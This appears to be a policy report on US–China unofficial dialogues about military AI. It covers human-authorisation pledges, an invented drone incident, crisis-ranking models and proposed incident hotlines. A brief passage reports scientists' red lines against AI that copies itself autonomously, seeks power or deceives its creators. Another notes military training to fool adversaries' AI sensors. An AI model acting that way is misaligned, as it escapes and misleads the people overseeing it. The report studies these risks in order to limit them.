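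**Faked official communications.** A state could use AI to imitate an admiral's voice on a crisis hotline. Kahl would pair a promise not to fake such messages with agreed ways of verifying text and voice communications. This is the most practical of his three pledges because the checks would work even if one side cheated. An officer who receives a suspicious call can ring back on another line and ask for a code phrase. The check may not reveal who made the fake, which could be a third country or a group of hackers, but it would prevent the officer from acting on it. Neither military would give up much by agreeing, because each needs the other to believe its messages in a crisis.

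Kahl's pledge would not protect the public because it applies only to official channels, which the two governments control at both ends. Dong Ting is concerned about fake videos that spread online and force governments to respond before anyone has established the facts. She estimates in CISS's report that making a realistic video takes minutes, while a professional forensic check takes days or weeks. Hass and Kahl asked in 2024 where the limits on AI in state information campaigns should lie, but the pledge does not cover those campaigns.

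**Human authorisation in peacetime encounters.** The pledge would require "affirmative human authorization for any weapons employment", including by AI-enabled platforms, in peacetime encounters between militaries. Kahl's examples are air intercepts, in which fighters approach a foreign military aircraft to identify or follow it, and maritime shadowing, in which one navy's ships trail another's.

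### An air intercept under the pledge

Suppose an American patrol aircraft is flying over the South China Sea with an armed drone as its escort. A Chinese fighter comes up alongside and turns sharply towards it. The drone's software interprets the turn as the start of an attack. Whether the drone may fire depends on what the human does:

- **The software fires by itself.** This breaks the pledge.
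- **The software will fire in five seconds unless the operator stops it.** This also breaks the pledge, because silence is not affirmative authorisation. Kahl's wording is stricter here than Sun's, which accepts a human on the loop for identifying targets.
- **The software asks, and the operator approves within five seconds.** This keeps the pledge, though Sun warns that in many systems such approval is only a formality.
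- **Before take-off, the operator approved firing at any aircraft that came within 200 metres.** The two governments could disagree about this one.

Disagreement over prior approval is likely because there is already an American argument for it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, held that once a person authorises an attack on "a target or group of targets", the later steps can run autonomously without removing human accountability. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore say that someone had authorised the shot before take-off. The Chinese government would probably answer that nobody had decided to shoot at its pilot. But the commission also said that a rapidly changing environment may call for more frequent authorisation, and an intercept changes by the second. Negotiators could settle the matter by requiring a person to approve each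 shot at a particular aircraft during the encounter.

They would also need a rule for jamming. If the Chinese fighter cut the link between the drone and its operator, the drone would have to hold its fire. The Americans could reduce this problem by putting the operator aboard the patrol aircraft, where the shorter link would be harder to jam. If the escort were an ordinary fighter, its pilot would be the human authorising fire, and the pledge would change nothing.

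The pledge would be harder to keep on ships. CNAS (2022), the Washington think tank, noted that nuclear command systems in the United States and China still required a human decision, while shipboard defence systems that might be involved in a naval confrontation did not. If a Chinese destroyer five kilometres behind an American one fired a missile at 300 metres per second, it would arrive in about 17 seconds. A missile three times as fast would take less than six. The American captain would not want the ship's defences to wait for an officer's approval before shooting it down.

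Kahl's phrase "any weapons employment" would cover those defensive shots too. An exception for defences that fire only at incoming missiles would make the pledge easier to accept, but automatic defences can mistake a reconnaissance drone for a missile. Shooting down a drone could start the kind of crisis the pledge is supposed to prevent, even though it would kill nobody.

A breach of the pledge would be obvious only if a weapon fired. A drone could fly a hundred intercepts with automatic firing switched on without the Chinese pilots beside it knowing. Both sides almost never shoot in peacetime, so the absence of shooting would not show that they were keeping the pledge. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* offers a model for accidents with autonomous systems: the rules for unplanned encounters at sea that American and Soviet leaders agreed in the 1970s, which calmed tensions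 between their navies. Those rules dealt largely with behaviour that captains could see, such as dangerous manoeuvres, but a captain can't see another ship's software.

The pledge would still make it harder for a government to blame the algorithm after a shot, as one side did in the Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise, because doing so would mean admitting a breach. Governments would therefore have more reason to switch off automatic firing beforehand. The pledge could also backfire. If a weapon did malfunction, the government would have to either admit that it broke its promise or claim that an officer killed the pilot on purpose, and some governments would say nothing. Participants in the Thailand series, which ran the exercise, wanted another restraint to follow an accident. According to DefenseScoop, they hoped for standards that would assure each side that the other had found and fixed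 the fault before using the system again.

The United States and China would give up very little by keeping the pledge in ordinary times, since neither wants its drones to start a war during a routine patrol. It would be harder to decide when ordinary times end. In a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, neither government might admit to being at war, and each would have a reason to say that the pledge did or did not apply. The Belfer Center at Harvard expects senior American policymakers to restrict autonomous weapons in a blockade anyway, to missions such as collecting intelligence or laying advanced smart mines. But it also expects better defences against drones to make the need for fully autonomous weapons more urgent, because jamming and false satellite-navigation signals defeat drones that depend on outside help. Both countries would therefore give up more by keeping the pledge as jamming improved.

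### Do the easy limits cost anything?

Critics argue that the one limit the teams clearly agree on, keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons, is worthless because nobody wanted to give AI that control. In Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), one expert said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed such a system would lose office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up consequential decisions. China's Chairman Responsibility System already reserves the highest military authority for one man. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, acknowledges in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the presidents' statement "may sound like diplomatic low-hanging fruit".

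China's delay in promising human control over nuclear weapons suggests that Beijing saw some drawback in the promise. After the American and Chinese presidents met in November 2023, Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reported that China would not yet commit to keeping autonomy out of its nuclear command and control. In September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, and it did not join the presidents' narrower statement until two months later. Its reasons may have been diplomatic, such as dislike of the Seoul text's breadth or reluctance to give Washington something it wanted, and China may have had no plan to let AI launch missiles.

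A Soviet precedent also complicates the claim that no authoritarian leader would automate a nuclear decision. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, often called Dead Hand, to make sure its missiles would launch if an attack killed the leadership. The system kept a few officers in the launch process, which supports the critics, but it shows that fear of a surprise attack can push a government towards automation.

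Some supporters of the promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control accept that states give up little by making it, but defend it as a start. The China analyst Matt Sheehan told Axios (*What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*, 2024) that human control was "not a huge sacrifice, but is meaningful symbolism". This defence depends on stricter limits following. CNAS (2026) recommended that the Trump administration reaffirm human control and move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with the details that the principle leaves out.

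Hawks in Washington have the opposite worry, that limits on AI would harm the United States too much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat" while American law makes Washington comply, and because China is behind in critical areas. China's refusal in Seoul fits this badly, since a government that planned to sign and cheat could easily have signed. The institute could reply that a nuclear pledge would not have slowed American AI and so offered Beijing no advantage. The suspicion is mutual in any case. An analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* says that states fear adversaries will "free-ride" on rules that nobody can verify, and that this is one reason neither power signed the declaration.

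Cheating is a serious danger for the pledge on NC3, because a state could secretly plant malicious code in the other side's systems while the other side kept its word. It matters much less for faked communications, since the call-back and the code phrase protect an officer whether or not the other government is honest.

Allen's 2020 essay gives another reason to accept a limit that requires little sacrifice. He argued that militaries resist restraints more once they have paid for a technology and built it into their plans, and that most AI-enabled weapons were still immature. That argument is weaker now for drones, which armies in Ukraine have adapted to withstand jamming and would not readily give up. It is stronger for nuclear launch decisions, because neither the United States nor China is known to have given AI the final say.

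## How might AI cause a military crisis, and what did the experts propose to contain one?

Pledges of restraint would prevent some accidents with military AI, but others would still happen. So the experts also studied how an accident would start a crisis and what the two governments could tell each other once it had. Their fullest account is the joint paper that Brookings published in November 2025. Melanie Sisson wrote the main text, Kahl, Sun and Xiao each replied to it, and Sisson added a closing comment. CISS posted Xiao's part on its own site on 18 November.

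Sisson separates governance, which makes a crisis less likely, from preparedness, which protects civilians once one has begun. Governments can't do everything at once in either area, so she offers a model of how a crisis unfolds and ways to decide which dangers to address first.

### Four phases and seven causes

An "AI-powered military crisis", in Sisson's terms, is an encounter between states that passes through four phases. In the initiation phase, an AI-enabled system fails or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way. In the action phase, the system does something that other states can see. In the effect phase, that action causes harm, which may be to civilians, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment. In the response phase, the harmed state may repair the damage, fight the military it holds responsible or retaliate in some other way. If the response also relies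 on AI, another system may fail and start the cycle again.

Suppose an American armed drone is escorting a supply ship through the South China Sea when a Chinese coastguard cutter approaches. The cutter is a former navy corvette whose missiles have been removed, but the drone's software labels it a missile boat preparing to fire. An operator on the supply ship sees a confidence score of 94 per cent, has a few seconds to decide and approves the shot. The missile kills ten of the cutter's crew. Because a person authorised the shot, it would not break the pledge Kahl proposed for peacetime encounters.

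Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure and four kinds of government use of AI that can start a crisis. Any of the seven could explain this crisis.

| What went wrong | Sisson's category |
|---|---|
| The developers used too few pictures of coastguard ships | Identifiable error in the AI model |
| Engineers cannot find out why the software chose "missile boat" | Unidentifiable error in the AI model |
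| Sun glare on the water spoiled the image | Unintentional signal distortion |
| A Chinese jammer fed the drone false signals on purpose | Intentional disruption |
| A Chinese jammer on a test scrambled the drone's sensors | Accidental or unauthorised disruption |
| An officer armed the drone without permission | Accidental or unauthorised destruction |
| Washington ordered the strike and blames the software | Intentional destruction |

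In all seven cases, officials in Beijing would see a missile from an American drone hit a Chinese ship. If a Chinese jammer caused the mistake, China would have started the crisis in which its own sailors died, and Beijing might not know it. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the Chinese military trains troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. An American investigator would have to consider deception even if the real cause was glare.

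The categories also overlap. If the training pictures were at fault, the shot was a technical failure, but it was also accidental destruction by a government, because an American operator approved it. If criminals had fed the drone false images, the incident would fit none of the seven categories. Sun suggests sorting risks by who or what starts them, including non-state actors.

Sisson's main concern is harm to civilians, but the missile's effects are hard to classify that way. China's coastguard answers to the Central Military Commission, so on a strict count the missile may have killed no civilians. The deaths could still start a war.

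Beijing's response could range from a private alert to an attack on the convoy. RSIS (2026) recommends that crisis procedures separate internal alerts and reversible preparations from visible troop movements, public statements and commitments to allies, because visible steps can close off diplomatic options before anyone has worked out what a warning means. Suppose Beijing sends its own drones to shadow the convoy, and their software labels an American rescue helicopter as an attack aircraft. The crisis would then return to the initiation phase, and the people managing it would be angrier than before. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, warns that AI could speed up a battle until commanders lose control of it, or tempt them to escalate, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

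### Three ways to rank the danger

Sisson offers three ways to rank the possible causes of a crisis. Governments can multiply an event's probability by its seriousness, count the foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis, or ask how soon the technology will be ready for military use.

To show how these work, this table compares the drone with two other accidents. In one, AI hacking software attacks the wrong target, a possibility that CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) raises, and shuts down a hospital. In the other, warning software falsely reports a nuclear attack, and a war follows. The figures are illustrative.

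| Accident | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone misidentifies a ship | 1 in 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Hacking software hits a hospital | 1 in 10 | 20 | 2 |
| False nuclear warning, higher guess | 1 in a million | 100 million | 100 |
| False nuclear warning, lower guess | 1 in a billion | 100 million | 0.1 |

When the crises are ranked by probability times seriousness, the false warning comes first using the higher guess of its probability and last using the lower one. Nobody has the data to choose between the two guesses. Sisson says there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered crisis, and Sun adds that there is too little data on real AI failures in military settings.

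Seriousness is no easier to estimate. The drone's score counts only the ten deaths on the cutter. If one such incident in a thousand led to a war that killed a million people, the expected toll would rise by 50 deaths a year, a hundred times the original figure. The harm therefore depends mostly on how governments respond, which a ranking based only on the first accident leaves out. Their response depends on hotlines and procedures they have not yet agreed on.

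**Number of scenarios.** Counting scenarios avoids the need for probabilities, but the count depends on how finely a planner divides them. For the drone, one planner might list three kinds of ship in three seas and get nine scenarios, while another might write "misidentification at sea" and get one. If both list five targets that the hacking software might hit by mistake, the first will rank the drone above the software and the second will rank it below. Sisson concedes that the count omits scenarios nobody foresaw. Unless planners add a measure of harm, a system with nine minor scenarios also outranks a system with one catastrophic scenario. Sun sees another use for scenarios, since accidents in contested waters or along land borders could serve as cases for joint exercises.

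The drone ranks high on nearness to use because militaries are already fielding similar technology. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* cites a February 2026 SIPRI analysis that documented Chinese work on AI for managing warships and on autonomous systems for surveillance and strikes. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the US military used AI to prioritise targets and help plan operations in its war on Iran, in which it struck more than 13,000 targets.

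Sun calls this perhaps the most practical of the three methods, since it directs attention to what armies are about to deploy. But it requires knowing what they are about to deploy, and Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the Chinese military has integrated AI into its forces. Sun also worries that an immature technology could "suddenly leapfrog into use" while governments are busy with older ones. If Allen was right in 2020 that militaries resist limits on technology they have already paid for, a weapon will reach the top of this ranking at about the time its owners are least willing to restrict it.

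Sisson sees no reason to trust one method more than the others, but she thinks governments should still act. They can combine the methods and decide how much weight to give to civilian harm. Sun would start with systems close to deployment and monitor newer ones. This would mean dealing with the drone case first and only monitoring the risk of a false nuclear warning. That order makes sense only if outsiders can tell when a warning system starts using AI, which SIPRI's survey suggests is difficult.

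### What the co-authors dispute

Kahl, Sun and Xiao all welcome the model. They disagree about what stands in the way of using it.

Kahl doubts that either government could verify the other's limits on drones like the one in the example, because military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI and hard to detect inside a drone. As AI spreads into almost every system, an inspector would need access to almost everything, which would expose secrets and weaknesses. Kahl therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures, which help both sides even without a verifiable agreement.

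Sun wants more detail about the machines' errors. He separates errors that engineers can understand, such as flawed data or a disconnected sensor, from those they can't, such as the opaque decisions of a neural network. Militaries would log the understandable errors by type and impact. For the opaque ones, they would write regular reports on cases in which a system's decision differed sharply from what they expected. For example, reports that the drone's software had mislabelled converted corvettes in every kind of weather would suggest a problem with the training pictures, while reports that it had done so only when the sun was low would suggest glare.

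Sun doesn't say whether the other government would see these records. The US Navy would probably keep them secret because they would show a rival how to fool the drone. Secret records could help engineers prevent the next accident, but they wouldn't convince Beijing that this one was an accident.

Sun also says that the credibility of human control "must be demonstrable", because human approval is often a formality. The operator on the supply ship was in the loop but had only a label, a score and a few seconds. A table from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, shows how a person's judgement narrows as software does more. The person keeps control of the analysis when the software gathers data and makes recommendations, but once it ranks options and shapes courses of action, it begins to influence what the person perceives before they deliberate.

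Assurances that humans control military AI are easier to find than evidence that they do. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the Chinese military's newspaper asserted the human commander's final authority 45 times in its 2018 articles about AI and command, and 153 times in 2025. This shows that the newspaper's editors think the principle is important, but not what operators do. Operators' records would be better evidence. Few people would say an operator was in control if the records showed that they had approved all 500 recommendations they received, in about three seconds each.

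Xiao thinks the trouble begins with the competition over AI, before any machine fails. She sees the whole competition as a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. In her account, American officials grew fearful as China's economy and technology advanced, and restricted Chinese access to critical technology. Beijing saw the restrictions as an attempt to contain its development. Xiao thinks Sisson's difficulty in finding an agreed ranking is related to the same dilemma. In November 2025 she wrote that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward", whereas most of Kahl's measures are meant to work between governments that don't trust each other.

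Since then Xiao has moved closer to Kahl. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), she argued that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition, although she still thought official talks would need "a minimum level of mutual confidence" to make real progress. She suggested that governments could help by not imposing new sanctions just before a meeting.

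Qi thinks the rivalry is worse than a classic security dilemma, in which each state only wants to be safe. Qi argues that China and the United States are both dissatisfied with the status quo and hope AI will change the balance in their favour, so they could "win the race but lose security". If Xiao's diagnosis is correct, the two governments could calm each other considerably by showing what they are building and why. If Qi is right, each has good reason to hide its best work, and exchanging information will help mainly with accidents, which neither wants.

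In her closing comment, Sisson accepts that the model leaves out the technical detail and the politics. She says people usually discuss military AI either in technical terms that policymakers can't use or so generally that no principles emerge. She kept the model simple so that participants would discuss the concepts and values behind decisions instead of describing real or imagined events. But participants can learn things from an invented accident, such as the Green-Land exercise, that they don't learn from four abstract phases.

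### What to agree before an accident

Kahl proposes three exchanges of information that the governments could set up in advance.

Under one proposal, the two countries would make a shared list of the ways AI systems fail and the incidents that result, sorted by Sisson's three rankings. They would also agree on definitions of her four government uses. This would help because the two teams' definitions of "loss of control" already differ.

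The table of causes is of little use in the first hours, though, because even the navy that fired may not know which row applies. Elmgren and Koh offer a test based mainly on consequences in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which they wrote at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after the May 2026 summit. They define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an "urgent large-scale response". They exclude problems that develop slowly, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. It is unclear whether ten deaths on a cutter would count as large-scale.

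Kahl proposes that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapons, and document their procedures without sharing code. Before the accident, the Pentagon could have told Beijing that it tests its software on coastguard ships as well as warships, and that its drones hold fire when an identification is doubtful. Chinese officials would then have had some reason to believe the shot was a mistake.

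Qi is more cautious and suggests "limited and localized" sharing of testing practices, perhaps in the future. Both governments have reason to limit this sharing. If China knew exactly which images the software couldn't classify confidently, it could disguise a warship to resemble them and avoid attack. A military may also publish principles without following them.

**Notice of exercises.** In peacetime, each military would tell the other before holding an exercise with drone swarms or other autonomous systems, and would share any safety lessons afterwards. Sun would also have them give notice of deployments and report after operations. If Beijing had known that American escort drones would be training in the area that week, it could have kept the cutter away, or at least considered an accident more likely when the missile hit.

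Kahl's argument about the spread of AI makes the rule hard to write. Once most ships and aircraft carry some AI, nearly every exercise will be AI-enabled, and a rival would learn little from having them all announced. A threshold that the other side can check, such as more than 20 drones in the air at once, would be clearer. An exercise can also be a cover for an attack, so notice would reassure a rival less when tensions are high.

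### The first hours

Kahl also calls for standard procedures for when an AI-enabled system causes an unintended effect. Xiao explains the danger with a sentence from CISS's June 2026 report: "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". In her September article, she adds that governments may have little time or information to tell the difference.

The existing hotlines are poorly suited to containing such a crisis. Elmgren and Koh write that the Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Chinese officials did not answer the main Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the military line during the disputes over Pelosi's visit and the balloon. Even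 an officer who answered might not know enough about AI to explain what had gone wrong.

Dong draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one message from Nikita Khrushchev. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and used it during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong argues that the hotline settled none of their basic disputes but more than once gave leaders a few hours to avoid an irreversible decision. To guard against AI-generated fakes, she wants the two governments to consult for a few hours when a suspicious video appears in a crisis, before either responds in public.

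Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She points to an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the most advanced systems but governments have the power to act. The two governments agreed that September to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

### Qi's narrow channel

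Qi's proposal is the most precise about what people should say on such a line. He would use it only to "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". In the case of the cutter, officials would first confirm that a missile had hit it and that the reports were not fake. They would then ask whether the fault affected one drone or every drone with the same software, whether the system was damaged, whether someone had deceived it, and whether the fault was spreading. They would not try to resolve the crisis or settle blame during the call.

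He also suggests a short template for the message. This is how the Americans might fill it in.

| Item | Message about the cutter |
|---|---|
| Time window | One launch at 14:02; no others in the past 24 hours |
| Affected sector | One escort drone; 30 more in the region run the same software |
| Preliminary confidence in attribution | High that our drone fired, low about the cause |
| Signs of spoofing | Possible jamming in the sensor data; we are still checking |
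| Steps to contain the spread | We are landing all 31 drones within the hour |

The third item fits poorly with Qi's wish to leave blame for later. Elmgren and Koh exclude attribution and would use other channels for clearly hostile incidents that have been traced to a state. Excluding it would make little difference in the case of the cutter, because Beijing would already know whose missile it was. Beijing would want to know whether anyone in Washington had meant to fire it, and no message can prove that, because a government that had ordered the strike would send the same message.

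The containment step, grounding the drones, is better evidence because Chinese radar could watch them land, and a government that planned to attack again would be reluctant to ground them. But a promise to ground drones automatically after an error would be dangerous, since a rival could jam one drone into making a mistake and remove the whole escort. The Americans would have to decide case by case and accept that they would sometimes keep the drones flying.

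It is also unclear which line should carry the message. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum where the two countries would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea, which they say show that such meetings can last when the agenda is narrow and both sides find them useful. For accidents with military AI in the physical world, they would use existing defence channels, including the phone line that needs 48 hours' notice.

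Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts for the line, since governments are quicker to cut military contacts than civilian ones in a political dispute. They suggest the State Department as the American host, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. China's foreign ministry and internet regulator would do the same work. Staff on both sides would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the line working.

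Neither arrangement suits the cutter case well. The defence line has gone unused in past crises, and the civilian one would connect people who don't have the drone's records. Elmgren and Koh mention the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which might fit better because it has a State Department director and a serving senior military officer as deputy. In their AI version, someone from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would replace the officer, which makes more sense for a runaway language model than for a missile that has hit a ship.

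## What other unofficial channels link Chinese and American experts?

Six days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, John Ruwitch described a "buzzing" network of unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (18 September 2026). Think tanks and universities run most of the talks. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, had joined several in Shanghai and Beijing that summer.

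Judging by what the organisers have published, only one other continuing US–China series focuses mainly on military AI. INHR and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) run it together. The other channels cover trade, the general state of relations or the safety of the most advanced AI models.

### The other military dialogue

INHR and CNAS call their series a trilateral dialogue. The three parties are Americans, Chinese and a group from eleven other countries, including France, India and Russia, according to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). Retired generals, diplomats, technical specialists and people from companies take part, and the charity Founders Pledge has paid for the meetings.

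This is almost certainly the series that met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop did not name the hosts, but participants told it that biology would be their next subject, and INHR records that its dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology in Thailand that month. Jack Shanahan, who attended, is also a fellow at CNAS (CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026)). A former official told DefenseScoop that someone first suggested AI as a topic for the series around 2018. If so, this group may have started on AI slightly before the Brookings and Tsinghua teams.

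The voluntary code the group was drafting around 2020 may be the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, a draft produced by two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts. The centre lists almost the same kinds of participants as CNAS does for the later meetings, so the consultations were probably part of the same series under an earlier host.

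The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue wanted to find out whether experts could agree on limits in private before AI weapons became too common to restrict, a worry Allen also had in 2020. According to its release note, the experts agreed that "considering restrictions such as those" in the code could make the systems safer, which falls short of agreeing to accept the restrictions.

The group made more progress when it turned from limits to testing. In December 2024, after nearly two years of work, American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed a list of 22 practices. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the list, and the fuller version is *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation).

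The practices would have caught some of the possible faults in the imaginary drone that mistook a coastguard cutter for a missile boat. Testers would have had to try its software in conditions close to those at sea and plan for an enemy who tries to fool it. A navy that had tested the drone in the Atlantic would have had to test it again before sending it to the South China Sea. Testers would also have had to check that the operator could supervise the software under operational conditions, which would make human approval more meaningful.

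The experts mostly listed questions on matters where the two militaries' interests diverge. They suggested that governments consider standards for investigating serious accidents, but left open which accidents would count, whether an investigation could go beyond the country concerned and how much the military would disclose. They wanted militaries to keep the errors of systems that use generative AI within "negligible limits" but gave no figure, although one Chinese participant had proposed a 75 per cent safety level earlier in the series. In the last and strictest item, they asked states to proceed with "caution, pause, and review" until they have more experience, but did not name any weapon that states should hold back.

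This history fits an argument in China-US Focus that Track II talks on military AI are most productive when they concentrate on practice rather than principles.

The group on AI and biology published 20 recommendations in December 2025. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, including Johns Hopkins University's health security centre, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Under the recommendations, governments would require manufacturers of synthetic DNA to screen customers' orders, and people testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities would avoid making a pathogen to prove that a model has those abilities. CNAS helped to draft the text but did not sign because it does not endorse documents as an institution, and INHR says that not every participant necessarily agrees with all of it.

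The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also held the four China–Europe meetings with CISS in 2024 and 2025. Besides the case of the misidentified ships, the participants discussed an AI-enabled weapon that causes unintended harm in a land war, and whether the designers, the operators or the people who supervise the decision should answer for it. They asked for defence and foreign ministry officials to attend future meetings as observers (Tsinghua CISS), as officials already do at some Brookings–Tsinghua rounds.

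### Party, trade and energy channels

The channel closest to China's leadership is a Track 1.5 dialogue between the Asia Society, an American nonprofit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party, which manages the party's foreign contacts. It began in 2023, and its second round was in June 2024. About 40 officials, scholars and business people attended the third, in Beijing on 25 August 2026. Wang Huning, one of the party's most senior leaders, met the American delegates the day before, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) in the party-run Global Times.

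The theme was "constructive strategic stability", which here means steady relations between the two countries, not the military condition in the American glossary. AI came up alongside trade and political trust. Feng mentions no discussion of weapons and no joint text, but Feng's account relies largely on the party's own release and might leave out a difficult conversation.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital economy dialogue in October 2025. The seventh was a year earlier, so the series probably began around 2018. Much of the text the delegates agreed on concerns chips, rare earths and mobile networks. They also asked both governments to promote AI safety red lines through the United Nations and elsewhere, and to set up a dialogue among leading laboratories and safety experts on the risk of losing control of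 AI.

The delegates also proposed that neither country should conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations). This would limit what armed forces and intelligence services may do, although the text is about commerce. The delegates did not say what counts as an attack. If Chinese hackers copied a model from an American data centre without damaging anything, Washington would probably call it an attack, while Beijing could call it ordinary espionage.

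Less is public about other channels. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told NPR about a dialogue on economics that includes AI and helps each side learn how the other makes decisions. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, according to his Carnegie biography, which does not give their dates or agendas. Singer (2026) argued in May that the moment for AI diplomacy was much better than in 2024.

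On 5 December 2025, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy brought Chinese and American experts together in Vienna to discuss how they could collaborate on AI and nuclear energy. It published a chair's summary (GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026)), which organisers use when they want a record without asking participants to approve each sentence.

### The scientists' red lines

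The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists rather than former officials. They met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 (IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*). Each meeting produced a public statement. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the first three, and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto signed those from Beijing and Venice, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety* on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

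The Beijing statement sets out red lines for AI development. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators, as well as AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carries out serious cyberattacks.

In Venice that September, the scientists proposed ways for states to enforce these limits. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross them, and governments could bar anyone who broke global standards from their markets (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). The scientists also called for emergency planning and independent research into ways of verifying safety claims (summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024).

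These red lines restrict what developers build but do not cover most military uses. For example, a loitering munition that chooses its own targets and that nobody can recall would not violate any of them.

### Is it easier to agree about models than about weapons?

| Channel | Began | Discusses weapons? | Agreed text on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | 2019 | Yes | Very little; separate glossaries and individually signed essays |
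| INHR–CNAS | AI since about 2018 | Yes, mainly | Testing practices, 2024 |
| Humanitarian Dialogue's US–China consultation | About 2020 | Yes | Draft code of conduct |
| Humanitarian Dialogue and CISS (China–Europe) | 2024 | Yes | Hosts' summary, 2026 |
| Asia Society and Communist Party | 2023 | None reported | None reported |
| National Committee, digital economy | About 2018 | Only cyberattacks | Consensus Agreement, 2025 |
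| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 2023 | Only AI that helps others make them | Statement after each of four meetings |

Chinese and American experts have agreed on text about weapons, so agreement on the subject is possible. They have finished a text on how to test weapons, but their text on restricting them is a draft. The scientists at IDAIS took a few days to agree on prohibitions.

One reason is that scientists can sign statements on their own behalf. A computer scientist who endorses a limit on self-copying AI doesn't contradict official doctrine, while a retired general who endorses a limit on drones may be opposing a policy that former colleagues are carrying out. Companies, unlike navies, can also act apart from their governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recounts that China didn't join the governments' statement at the 2024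 AI summit in Seoul, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the companies' safety pledges.

Experts on AI models can also borrow definitions from outside the two countries. For the biology recommendations, INHR took its definition of biosafety from the World Health Organization and adapted its definition of a general-purpose AI model from European law. The United States and China each have an official position on autonomous weapons, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams ended up publishing the two side by side.

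Chinese and American researchers in civilian AI can read each other's papers and often write papers together. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), China has been the largest foreign collaborator of American researchers since 2017, but Americans without foreign co-authors do most of the research on AI safety. Joint work therefore explains less of the researchers' agreement on safety than one might expect.

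Military secrecy is a bigger obstacle. According to CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, the United States knew very little about how the Chinese military tests its AI or guards against accidents, despite repeated requests for dialogue. Shanahan told NPR that he has recently seen Chinese participants become more willing to talk, even though they think China is behind in some areas. But these participants are experts in Track II talks, and the armed forces may not be as willing.

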